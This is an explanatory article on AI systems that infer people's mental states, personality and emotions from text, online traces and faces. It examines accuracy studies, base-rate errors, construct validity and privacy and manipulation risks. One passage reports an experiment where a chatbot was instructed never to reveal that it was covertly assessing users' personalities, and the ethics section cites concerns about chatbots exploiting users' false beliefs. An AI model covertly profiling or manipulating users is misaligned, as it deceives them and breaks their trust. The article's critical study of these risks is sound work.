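# Ethical risks of AI systems that infer people's mental states from behaviour

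## What it means to infer a mental state from behaviour

Inferring a mental state means estimating a person's beliefs, intentions, emotions or psychological traits from observed behaviour when the person has not stated them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her edit a sick-leave note to her manager. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff tonight. The system infers that she may have an ongoing health problem and, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while sick, although she wrote neither of these things. The paper uses the example to explain a tool that showed eighteen ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own chats.

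People make such guesses about one another all day. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind: attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using these to predict their behaviour. In the classic test, Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a basket. A child who expects Sally to look in the box has understood that Sally's belief no longer matches the facts. The system in the email case is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether it has a theory of mind in any deep sense matters less here than that it produces the same kind of output as people do, a claim about someone's mental state.

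Companies and researchers already use this kind of output. Advertisers have profiled web users from their browsing for well over a decade, and Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements that draw on the context of a conversation. Chatbot makers want assistants that anticipate what a user needs. Some employers score job applicants' personalities from interviews or written answers, or estimate their staff's mood from messages. Health researchers look for signs of depression in speech, posts and phone use. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that has to notice its owner's false belief about where a cup is, and smart glasses that judge the wearer's emotional leanings from voice and face to tailor recommendations.

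### Observed, stored, inferred

"User woke up with a fever again" is an observation because it records something the woman typed. If the system saves that record and brings it back in a later chat, it has a memory, whether it keeps her exact words or a paraphrase. The conclusion that she may feel pressure at work is an inference. Monteiro and colleagues describe two steps, from messages to explicit facts and then from those facts to conclusions that nobody stated. In their plainest example, which doesn't involve feelings, "Works as a software engineer at Google" is an observation and "likely earns $180–250K" is an inference.

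The model infers both the salary, which the message doesn't mention, and the work pressure from general knowledge: what such engineers earn, and what is usually true of people who offer to finish a task while feverish. An inference about one person is therefore mostly a generalization about people who resemble her, applied to her. This also means that a user who opens her list of saved memories may find the fever but not the pressure.

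*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that monitors a person's screen and records propositions about that person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, "user is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0, while "user needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4. Together, these propositions form a user model, the set of conclusions a system holds about one user.

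### States, traits, beliefs, feelings

A state, such as anger or an intention to call in sick, is temporary, while a trait, such as conscientiousness, is a lasting disposition. Shaikh and colleagues account for this difference by giving each proposition a decay factor. Someone being a PhD student gets 1.0 because it stays true for years, while his debugging a memory leak gets 0.6 because it doesn't. States and traits are easy to confuse because behaviour happens in single moments, and a trait is a claim about all of those moments together. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that when researchers measure the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, as momentary states, only about 18% to 33% of the variation lies between people. The rest is the same person varying from one moment to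 the next, so one curt email is weak evidence that its writer has a disagreeable character.

A belief is true if it fits the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to fit it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. An intention is a desire that has become a plan. The woman with the fever may want to rest, believe that her manager will resent it, and intend to finish the handoff anyway. An observer who sees only the finished handoff could easily infer that she wanted to keep working.

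Inferring emotions takes a further step, because emotions depend on how events turn out compared with what a person expected and wanted. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled that step with a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal $100,000. If both split, each gets half; if one steals, the thief takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. The model infers from a player's choice what he probably valued and expected, compares that with the outcome, and uses the comparison to predict each of 20 emotions. Observers expect a player who split to feel joy, relief and gratitude if the other player also split, and disappointment, envy and contempt if the other player stole. The model matched these expectations well, but the researchers note that they tested agreement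 with other people's guesses and did not check what any player felt.

### The arithmetic of a guess

All of these inferences run backwards, from an effect (behaviour) to a hidden cause (a mental state). Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it:

P(state | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | state) × P(state)

The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the person is in that state. The last term is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone looks at the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one multiplies these two terms for every candidate state and then divides each product by the total.

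Suppose a worker logs off early all week and her employer's software has to estimate whether she has lost interest in the job. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prior probability that she has lost interest is 0.1, and a worker who has lost interest logs off early all week with probability 0.6. All other reasons together have a prior probability of 0.9, and under them the same behaviour has probability 0.1.

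- Disengagement: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- All other reasons: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Probability of disengagement: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 workers are disengaged, and that 60 of those 100 log off early, as do 90 of the other 900. Disengaged workers are six times as likely as the others to log off early, but a worker who logs off early is still probably not disengaged. Software that flags all 150 as disengaged will be wrong about 90 of them. Each of those 90 is a false positive, a person flagged as having a state or trait that they do not have. The share of a population that has the condition in question, here 10%, is called the base rate.

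The estimated probability that a worker is disengaged depends heavily on the prior. The same week of early log-offs yields a probability of 0.11 in a firm where 2% of staff are disengaged, and 0.72 in a firm where 30% are.

The list of explanations matters as much, but omissions are harder to notice because the arithmetic doesn't reveal them. "All other reasons" combines several explanations. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 workers have a sick parent, a new school timetable or an agreed early shift, and 82 of them log off early, as do 8 of the 800 workers who are neither disengaged nor in this group. Together, these are the same 90 workers as before. If the software's designers never thought of sick parents and timetables, and the software compares disengagement only with having no particular reason, the comparison is 60 against 8, and the probability of disengagement rises from 0.40 to 0.88.

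More computing power does not solve this problem. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) call the inference ill-posed because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and real-world data carry no labels showing which combination was the true one. Similarly, *Who Knows What* (2026) states that behaviour can be used to decide between rival hypotheses once somebody has specified the variables, how they depend on one another and how to score the evidence, which is a lot to specify about a person at work.

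Inferences from behaviour miss some things systematically. People often act out of habit, so it would be a mistake to read every action as the product of a plan, as Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. People also perform for an audience. In an example from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, house buyers feign disinterest to get a better price, and sellers learn to discount it. A worker who knows that software watches her log-off times may simply stay logged on, and then the old likelihoods no longer describe her.

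Knowing a person's traits, or what kind of mind they have, also narrows down which mental states to expect of them. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* develops this idea for human observers. But if a user model wrongly lists someone as anxious, the error will bias every later inference about their mood.

### Where the priors and the alternatives come from

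Engineers have three main ways of building such a system, and they differ in who supplies the prior and the list of alternatives.

The oldest method in commercial use is a statistical model trained on labelled behaviour. Researchers record the behaviour of a large group of people and, for the same people, collect a questionnaire score, an observer's label or a diagnosis. An algorithm finds the weights that best predict this measure from the behaviour, and the researchers check the predictions against the same measure in people they had held back. The model can then score people who were never assessed. The myPersonality project, which Cambridge researchers ran on Facebook, is the standard historical example. Volunteers took personality tests and shared their profiles. The researchers compressed the "Likes" of more than 58,000 users into 100 numbers per user and fitted a regression from those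 numbers to the test scores.

Such a model contains no account of why people act as they do. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, call this kind of inference cue-based. In its crudest version, an observer infers that someone wants an object because they reach for it. The model's prior, meaning how common it assumes a mental state to be, comes from the training sample. If half the people in the sample had depression but only one in twenty of the eventual users does, the model will overstate the probability of depression unless someone corrects for the difference. The model also doesn't weigh alternative explanations for the same behaviour, so it can't distinguish an employee with a sick parent from one who has lost interest in the job if both leave the same pattern in the log-off data.

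Inverse planning starts with a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions and uses it to infer which beliefs and desires would make an observed action sensible. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with a hungry student, three food trucks and a campus with two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat Korean food. Most people who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and wrongly believed the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, even though there was no Mexican truck on campus.

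To reach that answer, the model lists possible desires (how much the student likes each truck) and possible beliefs (what he thinks is parked where), with a roughly even prior over them. For each combination, it works out what he could see from each position, how a reasonable person would update his beliefs on seeing it, and which route he would then take, given a slight preference for walking less. It assumes that he usually, but not always, takes the best route. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations under which the actual walk was likely. The walk is unlikely if he wanted Korean food most, because the detour would have wasted effort, or if he wanted Lebanese food most, because he would have stayed.

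This is by far the most transparent of the methods, because the priors and alternatives are stated explicitly and anyone can dispute them. It is also the hardest to use outside the laboratory, because a researcher has to specify them. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tried to reduce this work by having an LLM, GPT-4o, propose 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each move was under each hypothesis. They then applied Bayes' rule by ordinary calculation, without the LLM. In their example, the diner walks towards a Japanese restaurant, gets close enough to see whether it is open, then turns round and eats Chinese food. The walk suggests that he likes Japanese food best if the Japanese restaurant was closed, but not if it was open.

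The hybrid gave "Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican" a probability of 48.4% in the closed case and 0.3% in the open one. Asked directly for the probabilities, GPT-4o alone gave 1.2% and 1.9%, so its estimate barely changed. Two more elaborate prompting schemes produced greater confidence that the diner preferred Chinese food, the option he ended up with. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better unaided. But the mistake is a natural one, and an advertiser who equates what people bought with what they wanted makes it too.

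The remaining method is to prompt an LLM to infer a person's mental states from their text. It has spread so fast because it needs no questionnaire scores or theory of action. In the tool that produced the sick-leave example, a small model first extracts factual observations from a user's messages. The program then retrieves related observations from earlier chats, giving more weight to recent ones. A stronger model proposes hypotheses that go beyond the facts, sorts them into categories such as identity, psychometric traits, relationships and goals, and assigns each a confidence level. A final step merges duplicates and strengthens or weakens claims. Monteiro and colleagues ran this on no more than 100 conversations per person, with up to four messages from each, and still got plenty of inferences for every participant to evaluate.

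The meaning of the 78% is less clear. Shaikh and colleagues, whose design the tool adapts, say that the way LLMs learn from their prompts can be loosely interpreted as Bayesian updating. But the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, and no one has written down a prior or a list of rival explanations that a reader could check. The wording of the question may instead determine which explanations the model considers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, sometimes take a shortcut on theory-of-mind questions by matching the answer options they have been shown, so options or hints in the prompt can produce misleading answers. A manager who asks whether an employee is "disengaged or burnt out" has already left out other explanations, such as a sick parent.

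### Risks that the researchers themselves name

Papers on machine theory of mind now often include a short ethics statement. These statements are forecasts, since none of the papers tests whether anyone comes to harm. The papers' experiments mostly measure accuracy on written stories and dialogues. The statements are still worth reading because the people who write them know what they are trying to build.

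Persuasion is the most common concern. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, worry about systems that influence decisions in social media, marketing and political campaigns. *PICTURE* (2026), which improves how LLMs track what a character does not know, raises a more specific danger, that a chatbot could detect a user's false belief and exploit it instead of correcting it. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can use speakers' mental states to forecast how a conversation will go. Its dialogues include counselling and charity appeals, and its ethics section mentions manipulation, targeted disinformation and the exploitation of vulnerable groups.

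A system that infers mental states also has to collect the behaviour it infers them from. Shinoda and colleagues mention that schools and workplaces might predict people's mental states without consent, and *DialToM* notes that models that track trust and forecast behaviour could be used for surveillance. Liu and colleagues add that when systems process visual and audio input as well as text, the signals themselves may leak private information.

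Inferences about mental states can also be wrong. Shinoda and colleagues fear that misreadings could lead to unfavourable decisions in health care and education, and add that people who rely too heavily on these systems may reinforce biases and produce false positives. According to *PICTURE*, the stories that researchers use to test these models can carry assumptions about social groups, and improving a model's score on the test might amplify them. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) raised models' scores on four benchmarks but warn readers not to take the gains as evidence that the models reliably understand mental states in the real world.

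More accurate systems would harm fewer patients and pupils by misreading them, but would also be more useful to manipulators.

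## How accurately personality can be inferred from text and online traces

Researchers usually test how well a system infers personality by correlating its scores with the same people's scores on a questionnaire. The correlation, r, is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation. Whether the questionnaire itself measures personality well is a separate problem. Published values for online traces and everyday text mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.6. A system at the bottom of that range does barely better than guessing, while one at the top judges personality more accurately than a friend does, so it matters which studies to believe.

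### Facebook Likes

The first large results came from the myPersonality project. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used regression to predict 54,373 users' scores on a 20-item personality questionnaire from their Likes. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. The median user had 68 Likes. Even one Like improved the predictions slightly, and each further one added less than the one before. Some associations are hard to explain. For example, users who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness.

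The paper's more striking figures, such as 88% for telling gay men from straight men, don't concern personality and use a different scale. The 88% is the chance that the model correctly identifies which of two men is gay, when one is chosen at random from the gay men and the other from the straight men, not the chance that it classifies a single user correctly.

Kosinski and colleagues wrote that Facebook Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself. Predictions from Likes correlated with openness scores at 0.43, while scores from the same people taking the test twice correlated at only 0.50. That is low for a questionnaire, so the comparison makes 0.43 look better than it is. For the other traits, the correlations for predictions were about half of those for repeated tests.

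Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared the computer's judgements with people's, using 86,220 volunteers and a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, against 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. Family members did not do much better than friends. Only a spouse came close to the computer, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*. The computer's scores also predicted some life outcomes, such as substance use and physical health, better than the friends' judgements. The longer questionnaire probably explains part of the rise from 0.43 to 0.56, because more questions give a steadier score to predict.

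Still, 0.56 is unusually high. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis of social media traces in which the averages ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and another in which the overall average was about 0.3.

### Two studies that disagree

All of these models needed data from thousands of people who had both left online traces and taken a personality test, but LLMs don't. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook status updates and asked for Big Five scores without providing any scored examples. The average correlation with self-reports was 0.29, about the same as for the purpose-built models, so anyone with access to a chatbot could now make inferences that had previously required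 a research project.

Since then, results have diverged. The most favourable are in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, March 2026). One sample spoke whatever came into their heads, and another kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial LLMs scored the speakers' personalities from their words. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as the usual benchmarks, which include ratings by people who know the speaker and models trained for the purpose. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest agreement. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

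According to *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release for the study, the researchers did not test AI against the judgements of close family and friends, although the release opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than close family and friends do. The benchmark is the level of agreement that earlier research found for other people. The release puts the number of participants at just over 160 across both samples. Even if all of them had been in one sample, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.52.

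In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that language models could barely predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from interviews. The study used 555 interviews, 518 with complete questionnaires, in which adults talked about their previous day and about stressful or happy events. Four models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, a Llama model and a small DeepSeek model) predicted each person's answers to ten items. Correlations between predicted and actual answers ranged from −0.18 to 0.27 for individual items, and every model's correlation was negative for "is outgoing, sociable". Combining the items into Big Five traits did not help, and neither did asking the models to reason step by step.

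However, the models were very consistent. When GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, agreement between its trait scores was 0.81 or higher, where 1 is perfect. A manager who reran such a tool to check it would get the same answer and might take that as confirmation, even though the model had only repeated its mistake.

### Why the results differ

The questionnaire is an obvious suspect. A ten-item test has two questions per trait, so a careless answer to one of them moves the score a lot, and no system can predict carelessness. If the system's scores have a correlation of r with a perfectly reliable questionnaire, the correlation with a noisy one will be about

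r × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that isn't noise. The same group's follow-up, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, estimates the reliability at 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. The best trait-level result of 2025 was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Dividing by √0.69 raises it to 0.30, which is still low.

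The same correction matters more for *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025), which also used a ten-item test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred personality scores from two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians, and these scores had correlations of 0.18 to 0.31 with the test results. Correcting for the reliabilities reported in the paper raises the average correlation from 0.25 to about 0.36. The short questionnaire may therefore explain much of the gap between this result and the better ones, but it does not explain Zhu and colleagues' result.

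Model size explains less of the inaccuracy than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues used small or cut-down models, but Marengo and colleagues used two of the leading models of the time and still found modest correlations. They also averaged over both models, both years and ten runs of each prompt, so a lack of averaging does not explain the result either.

Averaging models' scores helps less when the models make similar errors. Marengo and colleagues found that the scores from their two models correlated at roughly 0.7. If seven equally accurate models correlated with one another at 0.7, averaging their scores would multiply r by √(7 / (1 + 6 × 0.7)), or 1.16, raising it from 0.27 to 0.31. Adding more such models could raise it to at most about 0.32.

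A more mundane possibility is that Zhu and colleagues removed too much from the text. In 2025 they deleted punctuation and common words such as "I" and "the" from the interviews before giving them to the models, and a person's use of such words may well carry information. But in the follow-up they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions left in, and its best correlation was 0.16.

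One experiment tested how much accuracy depends on what people talk about. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, then take a 60-item personality questionnaire. They randomly varied the chatbot's instructions, and GPT-4 afterwards scored each transcript. The average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the questionnaire results was 0.44 when the chatbot was told to draw out information about the Big Five, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the person, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. The model and the questionnaire were the same in all three conditions, so the almost fourfold difference comes from the conversation.

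The chatbot that drew people out also had instructions never to reveal that it was evaluating them. Users found these chats as natural and pleasant as the ones in which it was just getting to know them, and more so than those with the plain assistant. So a company could get more accurate personality scores without making its product worse.

Two other studies support this explanation. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because they led people to write more that was relevant to the trait. When the researchers trained models to predict evaluations of the texts themselves, the correlation averaged 0.83. The models could judge the texts quite well, but the texts only partly reflected how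 people described themselves. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, held 20 short guided chats with each participant using Gemini 2.5 Flash and got correlations from 0.38 to 0.58. With only 33 participants, though, the 0.58 is compatible with anything from about 0.30 to 0.77.

The interviews that Zhu and colleagues used averaged almost 3,000 words but were mostly about particular events. One participant, who had just had a week full of recruitment events and group activities, rated their own extraversion 2.0 out of 5, while the model rated it 4.5. The model's score reflected a busy week rather than a lasting trait. More of the same text doesn't correct such an error. GPT-4.1 mini did badly with the first 100 words of an interview and better with the first 1,000, but its correlations were no higher with the whole transcript. Wright and colleagues may have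 got better results partly because one of their samples kept daily diaries, which spread the evidence over several days. That can't be the whole explanation, since their other sample just talked about whatever was on their minds.

### Training on labelled examples

In the follow-up study, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (continued its training) on interviews paired with questionnaire scores, then tested it on people it had not seen. The correlation rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, and was about 0.4 for neuroticism. For extraversion it was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another, and for openness the model did no better than chance.

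If that holds up, the interviews contained plenty of information and the prompted models failed to use it. But there is reason to doubt it, because the participants came from five earlier studies (of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults), and the interviewers asked different questions in each. If these groups differed in average conscientiousness, a fine-tuned model could score well by recognising a firefighter and predicting how firefighters typically rate themselves. Zhu and colleagues can't rule this out because they tested on a single held-out fifth of the pooled sample. Testing within each group, or on a sixth group, would address the problem.

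Another reason to treat the low figures with caution is that models have improved. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in Zhu and colleagues' tests, dates from August 2025, and the GPT-4 that Peters and colleagues used is from 2023. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well extract more from the same text. But they can't extract information the text doesn't contain, and missing information was the main constraint in the experiment with the three chatbots.

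### Ordinary chat histories

The plain-assistant result of 0.12 came from 15 messages, far fewer than a regular user writes, so it offers limited reassurance to people who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected the real ChatGPT logs of 668 people, a total of 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small, old language model, to sort users into three classes on each trait. It did better than chance in several cases, most clearly for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. This gain is relative, so if the baseline was a one-in-three guess, the model was right about 48% of the time.

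*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a news article, reports a higher accuracy of up to 61%, with agreeableness and emotional stability the easiest traits to predict and conscientiousness the hardest. The 61% is the best result from many combinations of trait and topic. If the three classes were equally large, it would correspond to a correlation above 0.7, far higher than other researchers have found with everyday text. More likely, the classes were unequal, which makes guessing easier, or the best result was partly luck. Longer chat histories gave better predictions, which is more worrying than the 61% because histories keep growing.

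People can't rely on the system's own estimate of how sure it is. According to Matšenas and colleagues, Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 for estimates from written text, but ChatGPT's confidence scores were a poor guide to which estimates were right. The 78% in the sick-leave example may be no more reliable.

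### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a whole group. One way to see what it implies for one person is to assume that predicted and actual scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculate how often the prediction puts someone on the correct side of the average.

Measure both scores in standard deviations from the average. The actual score Y is then partly the predicted score X and partly an independent error Z:

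Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

Plot X and Z as the two coordinates of a point. Because they are independent and normal, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The prediction is on the wrong side when X and Y have opposite signs, which happens in two wedges with an angle of arccos(r) each. Together they take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so the chance of being right is

1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

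The table applies this to some of the results above. The last column gives the outcome of a more ambitious use, selecting the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores to try to identify the tenth with the highest actual scores.

| Source of the prediction | r | Correct side of average | Picked for the top tenth and really in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Plain assistant chats, Peters and colleagues | 0.12 | 54% | 14% |
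| Interviews, best single item, Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 0.27 | 59% | 20% |
| Likes, extraversion, Kosinski and colleagues | 0.40 | 63% | 27% |
| Facebook friends, Youyou and colleagues | 0.49 | 66% | 32% |
| Likes, Youyou and colleagues | 0.56 | 69% | 36% |

In the well-known finding that computers judge personality better than friends do, the computers' advantage amounts to three more correct placements per hundred people. Neither computers nor friends are very accurate, given that random guessing would place 50 per hundred correctly.

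*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means that two measures share only 16% of their variance. At that correlation, if someone's predicted extraversion is higher than that of 84% of people, the best estimate of their actual score is only slightly above average, and the 95% range runs from the 8th percentile to the 99th. Users can reduce errors by acting only on extreme predictions, since a person whose predicted score is in the top 2% has at least an 81% chance of being above average. But the system would then give them no useful information about most people.

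None of this is much of an obstacle for an advertiser. Suppose a company has one advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people. To use invented numbers, 1.2% of viewers buy when the advertisement matches their personality and 0.8% buy when it doesn't. If the company shows the two at random to a million people, it makes 10,000 sales. If it matches them using predictions with r = 0.40, 63% of viewers see the right one and it makes about 10,520. The predictions are wrong for 370,000 people, but each mistake costs the company almost nothing. Even at r = 0.27, it would gain about 350 sales. The same arithmetic applies to political propaganda, which is why Cögendez and colleagues, as Desmarais reports, consider the risk small for an individual but major at large scale.

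Suppose an employer uses the same predictions to reject every applicant who seems to be below average in conscientiousness. Of every 1,000 people it rejects, about 370 are above average. If the predictions are equally accurate for job applicants, who have every reason to present themselves well, the employer's new staff will be somewhat more conscientious on average than if it had picked them at random. The employer benefits because, like the advertiser, it handles large numbers, but each of the 370 loses a chance at a job because of a wrong prediction. Zhu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model had the highest correlations of all, write that nobody should use such models to support high-stakes decisions without proper validation, ethical oversight and human review.

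## Whether the score measures the mental state it names

The correlation between a system's conscientiousness scores and those from a questionnaire shows how well the system reproduces the questionnaire's results, but both could still fail to measure conscientiousness. Psychologists say that a score has construct validity if it measures the psychological quality it is named after.

A score can be accurate, in the sense that it matches its labels, and still lack construct validity because it doesn't measure the mental state it names. Suppose a company pays people to label photographs as "angry" or "not angry" and trains software that matches their labels every time. If the labellers called every scowling face angry, including the faces of people reading small print, the software detects scowling rather than anger. Testing it on more photographs labelled by the same people wouldn't reveal the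 mistake.

Psychologists usually check a score's validity in two ways. A score for extraversion should agree with other measures of extraversion (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different qualities, such as intellect (discriminant validity). A system that gave talkative people high scores for everything could pass the first check but would fail the second. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, applied both checks to transcripts of 133 people who had talked to a chatbot about their vocational interests. Scores for personality and intellect passed about as well as scores from conversations designed to bring those qualities out. This is encouraging for developers, but it also means that people can reveal their personality and intellect in a chat they assume reveals only their views on careers.

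### What each yardstick leaves out

Both checks need something to compare the score with, and researchers mostly use self-reports, observers' labels, clinical diagnoses or later behaviour.

Only self-reports draw on the person's own access to their mind. But people may hide what they feel, and some can't put it into words or don't notice it. A questionnaire about traits also records a self-image, which may be flattering or mistaken.

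Most large emotion datasets use observers' labels, which are much cheaper to collect than self-reports but record how a person seems. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how far that can be from how the person feels. They trained a speech model on podcast clips that listeners had labelled for activation, meaning how calm or excited the speaker seemed. Then they tested it on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight after talking. They used the concordance correlation, which resembles Pearson's r but also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. The model scored 0.48 against outside listeners' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. A better model trained on listeners' labels wouldn't have helped, because the listeners' labels didn't agree with the speakers' ratings either (−0.04).

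The text models did better at judging whether a feeling was positive or negative, but their agreement with speakers was still only about 0.3, compared with above 0.6 for listeners. However, one LLM's agreement with speakers reached 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues, while it was near zero for the least significant. The same LLM had judged which monologues were significant, and the researchers reviewed only a tenth of its judgements, so the finding needs repeating.

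In an older dataset of acted conversations, observers' and speakers' ratings of the speakers' activation agreed at 0.56. But the speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were also judging as observers.

A clinical diagnosis combines what a patient reports with what a clinician sees and asks. It leaves out everyone who never sees a clinician, and it describes weeks or months, so it can't show how someone feels today. Clinicians also disagree. In the American Psychiatric Association's field trials for DSM-5, its diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and their agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

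A score can be checked against later behaviour, such as a resignation or a purchase, which is hard to fake and is often what the system's buyer cares about. But the same act can follow from many states of mind. If software labels a worker "disengaged" and she resigns because her partner has found a job in another city, the label correctly predicted her resignation but misdescribed her state of mind. The check also wrongly counts miserable workers as content if they stay.

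### Reading emotions from faces

Commercial emotion recognition developed from the assumption that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. As *From seeing to showing* recounts, Darwin treated facial expressions as an adaptation for communication, and the psychologist Paul Ekman later argued that people everywhere recognise the expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. If each emotion does have its own expression, software can identify the emotion from the facial muscle movements a camera records.

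Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm that people agree on which emotion a face expresses. In a typical one, participants matched each photograph of a posed face to one of a few emotion words. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, point out that the short list produces much of the agreement, which drops when participants choose their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that stands for fear in these experiments as a threat.

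Inferring an emotion from a face requires knowing how often people make that face when they have the emotion and how often they make it when they don't. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 4,487 participants in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, so neither number is exact. Otherwise, angry people may cry, smile or widen their eyes.

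There is hardly any evidence on the second point, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. That rate strongly affects how likely a scowl is to mean anger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls in a quarter of her angry moments. If she also scowls in 5% of her other moments, perhaps because she is concentrating, only about one scowl in five means anger. If she scowls in 1% of them, more than half do. Nobody selling a scowl detector knows which rate is closer to the true one.

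Even people with strong feelings don't always show the expected facial expression. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, the expression that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the winners said they were.

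Defenders of the link between faces and emotions dispute, among other things, what counts as a strong result. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, estimated that the full predicted expression accompanied its emotion at a rate of 0.13, or 0.23 with partial expressions included. They found a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression, and concluded that emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, because the association is larger than 76% of the average effects found in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

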